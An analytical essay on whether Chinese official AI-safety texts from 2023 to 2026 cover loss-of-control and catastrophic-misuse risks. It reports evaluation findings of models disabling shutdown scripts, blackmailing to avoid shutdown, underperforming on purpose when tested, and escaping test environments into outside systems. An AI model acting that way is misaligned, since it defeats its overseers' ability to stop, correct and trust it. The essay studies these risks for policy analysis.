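# Does Beijing's idea of AI safety include catastrophic and loss-of-control risks?

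## What "AI safety" covers in Chinese official language

China's leaders say that artificial intelligence must be safe and controllable, and Chinese regulators have based a growing set of rules and technical standards on those words. Outsiders disagree about what the words mean. Some think they are about protecting Communist Party rule, and that a "safe" AI system is above all one that does not produce speech the Party forbids. Others think they also cover dangers that worry many AI researchers elsewhere: that very capable systems could help people kill on a large scale, or could act against human intentions in ways nobody can stop. Foreign governments that want to negotiate with Beijing about dangerous AI need to know whether Beijing has the same dangers in mind.

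Observers disagree about whether China's idea of AI safety matches the West's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as the West. Alex Colville disputes that remark in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), arguing that political control comes first in the Chinese definition. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* similarly argues that the Chinese government has adopted a definition that ranks regime security above human wellbeing.

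### One word for safety and security

Chinese official texts on AI safety are hard to interpret partly because they all use the word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English translators have to choose between the two, and their choice can look arbitrary even within one speech. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, the official English text of an address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) asked how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and spoke of China's emphasis on "safety and security". The Chinese version has anquan in each place. Xi also used a stock formula, 安全、可靠、可控, which literally means "safe, reliable and controllable", but the official translators wrote "safe, secure and controllable", using "secure" for the Chinese word for reliable. The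 English wording is therefore a poor guide to which danger Xi had in mind.

Translators outside the government face the same problem. The title of one draft national standard uses anquan twice. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, renders the first as the "security" in "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety".

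The word anquan covers a wide range of risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding catalogue of risks from the national cybersecurity standards committee, uses it for illegal chatbot output, automated cyberattacks, foreign cut-offs of chips and software, and models that reportedly refused to shut down. An official who promises AI anquan may therefore mean censoring chatbots, protecting power grids from hackers or preventing AI from resisting its operators.

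Some narrower terms keep these apart. *Regime security* means protecting the Communist Party's rule, institutions and ideology. Chinese texts call its core "political security". A fake video urging soldiers to disobey the Party would threaten regime security. *Content control* means the rules that stop AI systems from producing speech the state forbids. When Colville asked a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI about Taiwan's democratisation, it answered that there was no such process.

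*Frontier risk* is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, through either *catastrophic misuse* or *loss of control* (失控). In catastrophic misuse, people use AI to cause the harm. For example, a terrorist group might get the missing steps for making a pathogen from a model. In loss of control, an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. An example would be a system that copied itself onto outside servers and defeated every attempt to switch it off. A model that disables a shutdown script during a test is much less serious, since the testers still have other ways to stop it, but such behaviour makes people take the larger scenario seriously.

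Content control is the most visible concern in Chinese rules for AI. The national standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 main anquan risks, with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A key body in drafting the standard helped write one set of sample questions, some of which test whether a model identifies human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. CSET judged that the draft standard primarily targets content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and defamation as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. In an earlier TC260 document, CSET found more than 30 risks, some familiar everywhere, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, and others specific to China's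 censored internet, such as those addressed by guidelines for answering questions about the political system.

This is strong evidence of what the Chinese state demands of public chatbots, but weaker evidence of official thinking as a whole, because a standard for such chatbots would probably focus mostly on censorship whatever else officials feared.

### The holistic approach to national security

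Official doctrine supports a broad meaning of anquan. In 2014 Xi told officials to build a national security system covering many kinds of security, including political, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, informational, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The official English name is the "holistic approach to national security", but there are many other translations. *Total National Security Paradigm*, a glossary entry from the Center for Strategic Translation, describes the idea as a "maximalist" conception of security that blurs the usual lines between internal and external threats and between security and economics or culture. The idea grew out of an old fear that hostile powers would bring down communist governments from within. It has also affected spending, and by the Party's congress in 2022 the government was spending more on internal security than on its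 armed forces.

The Chinese government ranks some kinds of security above others. According to Beijing Review's summary of a government white paper, the people's security is the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task". In practice political security takes priority, because by the Party's own account its rule makes the people secure.

Party leaders have since placed AI inside this scheme. In July 2024 the third plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng noted in *AI Policy in China* that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise where Ng works, reported that in February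 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session that put AI under "public security" with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. It also reported that a revised national emergency plan that month listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

Officials list AI alongside animal epidemics and unsafe food, which are not ideological threats, so they presumably see it at least partly as a physical or technical hazard that calls for prevention. But the lists don't specify which AI hazard they mean, and they also include cybersecurity, whose main regulator polices online speech. The doctrine is broad enough to cover almost any new danger without revision, so frontier risk can easily be included, and its inclusion proves little about its priority. An essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities,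 summarised by Concordia AI, even counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

The second half of the slogan, "controllable" (可控), is as ambiguous as the first. It can mean that humans control the AI, that the Chinese state controls it, or that no foreign supplier does.

The oldest meaning concerns who supplies the technology. According to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), the phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) had been in use for at least five years by 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made China's dependence on Cisco, Microsoft and other American firms look dangerous. In 2014, rules for banks' computer systems required certain products to use domestic intellectual property and a "controllable" supply chain, and required suppliers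 to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. China suspended the rules the next year under American pressure, but the idea remained. Brookings' *China as a "cyber great power"* (2021) reports that leaders at the industry ministry argued for "independent and controllable" (自主可控) networks by stressing that foreign ones tend not to be controllable.

State control was part of the same policy. The China Project found that Chinese internet law aims both to keep outside powers from controlling the country's networks and to secure the government's power to regulate and monitor what people do on them. This sense survives in current talk about AI. CCTV News' *时政微观察丨从这些妙喻读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026), a state television commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech, praised China for keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and cited rules in support, including those on recommendation algorithms and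 the governance of online content. A few lines later it repeated Xi's demand for human control, evidently treating the two as compatible.

The meaning of "AI safety" relevant to frontier risk is human control. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must remain "always under human control", and in the Chinese text he closed by urging timely improvement of measures to prevent loss of control (shikong). Official guidance also applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other bodies jointly issued guidelines in May 2026 under which users should keep the final decision over an agent's autonomous actions.

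Context usually shows which meaning is intended. "Independent and controllable" refers to suppliers, while "human control" and shikong ("loss of control") refer to the AI itself. The slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" is ambiguous on its own. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Xi used it at a Politburo session in April 2025, where he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and foundational software and for warning and emergency systems to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The concern there could be suppliers or the AI itself, and quite possibly both. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the same slogan in an essay that month, and Concordia AI read it as a sign of concern about loss of control. Given the history of the term "controllable", the slogan alone cannot support that inference.

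### Who speaks for Beijing

"Beijing" refers to a hierarchy of officials and bodies, and a statement carries more weight the higher its source. Party leaders are at the top: Xi, the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Politburo, and the plenums of the Central Committee. Plenums meet once or twice a year and set the country's overall direction, which is why Ng counts their documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven, was speaking from this level when he told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes.

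Ministries and regulators turn the leaders' directions into rules. The most important for AI is the CAC, which is also the main regulator of online content and data. The industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security also influence AI rules. TC260, a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance, drafts its texts with experts from universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

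People who can influence the state but cannot make commitments on its behalf rank below the standards bodies. Think tanks with official ties publish analyses that show which ideas are acceptable in policy circles. Scientists and senior advisers have access that is more personal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three of the best known as "policy entrepreneurs": Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Companies rank last, and the safety commitments that 17 of them endorsed in December 2024 have no binding enforcement. Concordia AI found that Alibaba's 2025 description of its own safety practice mostly covered compliance with Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

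More authoritative Chinese sources tend to give less detail about AI risks. The official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session did not mention generative AI or any specific way AI might go wrong. TC260 does describe specific risks, but it is a standards committee that does not decide national policy, so its documents may not reflect what the leadership fears.

Press reports also credit the framework to higher bodies than the committee behind it, TC260. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited the third edition to "the Chinese government", and The Straits Times credited the second to the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) states more precisely that TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released the second edition under the CAC's guidance. The CAC's role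 gives the text more standing than a committee's opinion but less than a government decision.

### Binding law and voluntary standards

China has binding regulations, most of them led by the CAC, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for these rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary reasons. China has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but in March 2025 the standing committee of the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research". In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that this research was accelerating. A "model law" by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes licences for high-risk uses and protection for whistleblowers, but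 it is an expert proposal, not a government draft.

Standards and frameworks are formally voluntary, but the distinction between voluntary and mandatory is less clear in practice. A company must assess a public chatbot's safety and then file it with the CAC before launch. Ng reported in 2024 that these self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document, the forerunner of the national standard with the 31 risks. When the regulator judges filings against a voluntary text, following it becomes close to a requirement for launch. It is uncertain how strictly the regulator does this. CSET, which also translated the final standard, doubted that the more stringent measures are enforceable amid cutthroat competition among Chinese developers.

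Something similar could happen to the framework. In a state television interview reposted by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the third edition is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. Ng similarly said that the CAC could use the filing system to ask developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, if it became concerned about that risk. So a voluntary text can still matter, but listing a frontier risk in it doesn't require developers to do anything until a regulator asks for a test.

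### Inclusion and distinctness

The dispute over what Beijing means by AI safety involves two questions that people on both sides often conflate. The first is whether authoritative Chinese texts mention catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and how much priority they give them. The official doctrine is so broad that a mention alone shows little. The issuer's rank, wording that could not refer instead to censorship or foreign suppliers, and any duty the text places on developers are more informative.

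The other is *distinctness*, or whether the concern would remain if Party rule were not at stake. Someone who holds the regime-security reading can fully accept inclusion and reply that the Party fears a runaway AI as it fears anything it does not control. Sheehan and Singer nearly raise this difficulty when they describe a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An AI that nobody could shut down would threaten both the Party and everyone else, so it is seldom clear from a text that warns of one whom the warning is meant to protect. The best evidence on distinctness comes from cases where protecting people and protecting the Party require different measures.

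## Loss of control and catastrophe in official Chinese texts, 2023 to 2026

It is easier to check whether Beijing's idea of AI safety includes catastrophic and loss-of-control risks than whether the idea is distinct, because the texts are public and TC260 has revised the most detailed of them every year. Judging how much each mention matters is harder.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed to all countries. Chinese bodies that write about AI safety still cite it as their starting point.

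In one clause, the Chinese government asks developers to make sure AI always remains under human control. This can hardly refer to censorship or foreign suppliers. But the clause appears among ordinary engineering goals, such as explainable models and accurate data, and the surrounding text doesn't describe how control might fail or what would happen if it did. Another clause calls on countries to act together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. It names no weapons, so it covers recruitment videos and online fraud as well as pathogens.

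The Initiative covers both frontier risk and regime security, but it is more specific about regime security. It says that suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. It also objects to countries disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies.

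Chinese institutions at first paid little attention to the human-control clause. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, cited the Initiative in the preface to its 2024 report on managing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告*, singling out the general line about making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

### From a distant scenario to reported incidents

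In September 2024, TC260 wrote in the first edition of its AI safety framework that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so might compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time a Chinese AI safety framework included an explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 also warned in that edition that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

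This wording clearly includes loss of control among the risks, but it shows little about how much priority TC260 gave it. The summary table in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists uncontrollable AI after a widening "intelligence divide" and challenges to the traditional social order. The law firm also notes that TC260 sorted risks by type without grading their severity, whereas the European Union's AI Act has four risk levels. The first edition therefore doesn't show whether TC260 considered a power-seeking AI more urgent than a biased algorithm.

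The intended audience is another reason for caution. In the introduction to its own English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 said it wanted to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. It may have included some risks partly because foreigners worry about them.

The second edition, from September 2025, made the scenario more specific. AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. This matters because it would leave regulators little time to react to early signs. TC260 also explained the weapons danger more fully, saying that models absorb basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists might extract it.

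TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. The commentary also referred to AI "breaking loose", which is hard to read as a euphemism for censorship. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reported that the edition also introduced principles for grading risks. These filled the gap that DLA Piper had noticed. Sheehan and Singer treat the document as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

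TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. The main difference from the earlier two is that it treats some of the danger as already visible. In the preface to the Chinese text, TC260 writes that AI is showing signs of speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. TC260 adds that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance".

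The catalogue of risks splits the subject in two. Present misbehaviour comes under "inherent" risks, meaning flaws in the technology itself. There TC260 says that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A separate box gives cases from industry reports:

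- Some models that received an order to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

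TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it and trust its safety test results. These are standard worries among AI safety researchers outside China, and they have nothing to do with what a chatbot says about the Party. The box names no models, but Chinese ones can behave this way too. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026, according to The Straits Times.

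The larger scenario is in section 2.3, on "derivative" risks, which are effects on society as a whole. TC260 says this category covers social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly "even" AI escaping human control. The section takes up about two of the catalogue's eleven pages, compared with about six for risks in the use of AI, including agents, robots and cyberattacks.

The third edition has a three-page appendix on grading risks, about a third as long as its appendix on managing the risks of agents. The grading principles set out three criteria: the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. Countermeasures should match the grade. The intelligence criterion helps with frontier risk because, in principle, a very capable model could receive a high grade before it had caused any harm.

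### The rest of the third edition

The third edition also contains the clearest official call to deal with catastrophe as such. TC260 says China should actively study shared norms for responding to "catastrophic risks" from AI. The call is only to study such norms, and it comes near the end of a long sentence of aims. Earlier in that sentence, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and preventing risk the "starting point and goal". Under another principle, TC260 promises an inclusive attitude towards AI research and room for error, then lists the harms that call for timely action. The list includes threats to human survival, after harms to the rights of the public, the public interest and national security.

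The framework also still covers content control and supply chains. TC260 warns that attackers or bad training data could lead models to produce illegal information. It blames the risk of foreign supply cut-offs on technological monopolies and export controls, closely following the 2023 Initiative. International talks on everything in the framework would therefore soon include American chip restrictions.

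Official publicity for the third edition paid little attention to its most alarming passages. The release notice, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable, but not loss of control or catastrophe. A state television report, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), does not mention them either. In it, an official from the CAC's data and technology centre named the gaps that most needed attention, including tests for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source components. A few days before the release, however, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the CAC, China's AI regulator, had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

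### What the leaders have said

One of the leaders' most concrete statements came in 2024, when Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*). The agreement limits how armed forces use AI and does not cover an AI that escapes its operators. Still, it shows that Xi accepted a specific rule about human control where the possible harm is enormous.

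Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 is less specific. According to Concordia AI, he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a threat that is very likely but neglected, and said that China would not take part in reckless competition. The danger he named was the competition itself, which could lead to many kinds of harm. Premier Li Qiang came closer to the subject of loss of control that July, when he told the World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

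The most authoritative text on catastrophic misuse is a white paper on arms control that the State Council's information office published in November 2025. It describes risks from the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as increasingly prominent. Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger (*AI Safety in China #24*). The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests the government mentioned chemicals to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted. If so, the focus on chemicals reflects diplomacy more than Beijing's view of which weapons are most worrying.

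Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is the strongest evidence from China's top leadership. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the concern at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Outsiders usually see only official summaries of such sessions, whereas in Shanghai he used the term in public.

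Arcesati is nevertheless unsure what Xi meant. She takes "loss of control" to refer to AI systems misbehaving, and thinks his distinction between inherent and derivative risks may show concern about flaws in the design of models. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Holding that idea does not require concern about risks such as a model copying itself to another server.

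In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She connects the change to the progress of Chinese models. When the models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying technology as a distant concern, but now that they are near the frontier, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The two motives could both be at work, because a government that builds more dangerous systems has more reason to fear them and to look responsible.

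In Washington that September, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control and called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse and abuse. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted his call for safeguards with President Donald Trump's resistance to curbs. Chinese official texts had used the phrase for almost three years by then, so Xi did not adopt it just for the visit, but he made it no more precise by repeating it.

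### Signs of low priority

The most direct evidence that frontier risk ranks low comes from CAICT. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as "medium-low" priority. It considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely and the technology already exists, even though the harm is smaller.

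This is a judgement about timing, and CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its method ranks any unprecedented catastrophe low until there are signs that it is near, which is a serious weakness if AI can make the kind of sudden leap that TC260 had described two months earlier. CAICT's estimate of likelihood may also be out of date already, because it came well before TC260 cited reports of models breaking into real systems.

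CAICT's testing followed the same priorities. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In tests that asked for code from a written description, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

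CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), published in January, cites foreign research on loss of control, including an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model got around a shutdown order in 7 of 100 trials and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs. It also mentions the red lines for AI that scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for. Yet the report opens by describing a worldwide turn, which CAICT seems comfortable with, from broad "macro" risks towards the practical safety problems of industry. As one sign of this turn, it cites France's decision to call its 2025 summit an "action" summit instead of a "safety" summit.

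The foreign ministry was blunter on the day TC260 released the third edition. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, sharply rebuked a new essay about the grave risks of AI by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" and that Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

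Beijing could have replied this way even if it believed the danger was real. Amodei had also described the race as one between democracies and authoritarian regimes, which would have drawn a rebuke whatever he said about risk, and a country that is catching up has an obvious reason to refuse a slowdown. The reply does show that Beijing's concern about frontier risk was not strong enough for it to explore the proposal in public or to separate the warning from the person who gave it.

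### The September 2026 summit

Ten days later Xi visited the White House. Lee reports that the American side announced an agreement to create a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments did not agree to slow AI development. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the two countries as having just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

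An incident channel is a modest step, but it is relevant because it makes sense only if both governments think an AI system could cause an emergency that crosses borders. It would be of little use for policing what chatbots say. "Super Intelligence" is the White House's term, so it should not count as evidence of how Beijing describes the problem. Before an earlier summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also warned, in remarks quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, that China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety is low. Talking and reporting incidents require little sacrifice, so neither tests that willingness much. In November, Xi again called for cooperation on safety as Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

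### Level of authority and weight

Official Chinese texts clearly include loss of control among the risks of AI. TC260 describes it in detail, and Xi has named it in public. Top-level statements cover catastrophic misuse less fully. TC260 covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the central government's white paper dealt only with chemicals, and in Washington Xi spoke of misuse in general terms.

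These texts are authoritative but have much less binding force. The frameworks are voluntary. The nearest thing to a duty is in the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and, according to The Straits Times, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that since issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has not rushed to make new binding law and has instead exerted influence through TC260's yearly updates. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the Chinese government had raised AI safety as a topic to think through but had not made up its mind. Xi's speech in July moved the topic up the agenda, but the texts since then do not show that the government has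 decided what to require of developers.

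## The scientists who warn of catastrophe and their standing with the state

Some of China's most eminent computer scientists have described the dangers of AI far more bluntly than their government has. Most of them hold no government post, so their warnings are evidence of what Beijing thinks only if officials listen to them and official texts change as a result.

### The Beijing red lines

The best-known of these warnings came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, started the dialogues in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues, and its partner for the Beijing meeting was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed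 research centre.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* (2024) reports that 24 people signed the resulting statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 13 Chinese scientists, executives or former officials among them. Besides Yao and Zhang, these included the government adviser Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the heads of BAAI, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from a Chinese ministry or regulator signed.

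In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers proposed five limits:

- Replication and improvement: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
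- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

All five lines concern frontier risk rather than political speech. To enforce them, the signers wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would get access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit. The signers also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Beijing would find the audit hard to accept because it would let outsiders judge Chinese regulation, and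 Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance stresses national sovereignty.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the research organisation that then ran the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI did not name the officials, and as an organiser it had good reason to report a warm reception.

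Later meetings built on the list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting in September 2024, said that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines like these. In Shanghai in July 2025, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists said that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing and an international body to coordinate verifiable red lines.

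The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signers' warning that groups with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signers thought biological misuse would soon follow, and they listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

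### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi

Yao has the highest standing of the Chinese signers. He holds the Turing Award, is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, and has signed the statements of all five dialogues. His remarks at the first one were mild. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records him stressing the need to work together as a global community. In May 2024 he signed a much stronger statement, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in the journal Science written with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Zhang, Xue and others. It warned that unchecked AI progress could end in mass deaths and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

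The next month, Xi replied to a letter from Yao, who had returned to China to teach 20 years earlier. In the published text, Xi praised Yao's teaching and research, and said he hoped Yao would keep training talent and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Xi did not mention AI safety. The letter shows that Yao had kept Xi's favour despite his warnings, but it does not endorse them.

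Zeng has been blunter in public. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said the near-term risk exists because people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the long-term risk exists because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. Zeng spoke as an invited expert, and China's ambassador spoke separately for the government.

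Zeng's later work was closer to the state. In 2025 he co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. According to Concordia AI's summary, the expert committee proposed a UN-centred framework for governing frontier risk, with cross-border testing, early warning and emergency response. The CAC therefore gave frontier risk an official platform, but in a form that suited Chinese diplomacy, since the United Nations is Beijing's preferred venue for such talks.

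Neither man can commit the government to anything. Yao, Xue and Zhang also sit, explicitly as individuals, on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety research.

### Concordia AI and its paper counts

Much of what outsiders know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which publishes research, hosts forums, advises on policy and tests models. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research institute, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

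Concordia AI also takes money from companies it evaluates. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Some findings were unflattering, including that the model, without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. Concordia AI urged caution about this result because models often detected that they were being tested.

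Concordia AI published editions of its main survey in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The survey draws on policy documents, company practices, expert statements, opinion polls and a database of technical papers. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

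Concordia AI counted a paper or preprint only if it had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied a frontier model, which mostly meant a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. It left out safety work on smaller models, the protection of model weights and data, and autonomous weapons. It also listed "key" research groups, each with at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 in the 2023 edition, which used much looser criteria.

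EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. That is nearly four times the earlier figure of 15, but 15 was a monthly average over six months and 57 is the count for a single month. AI research as a whole also grew quickly over those two years, so safety's share of it may have grown much less. The edition listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

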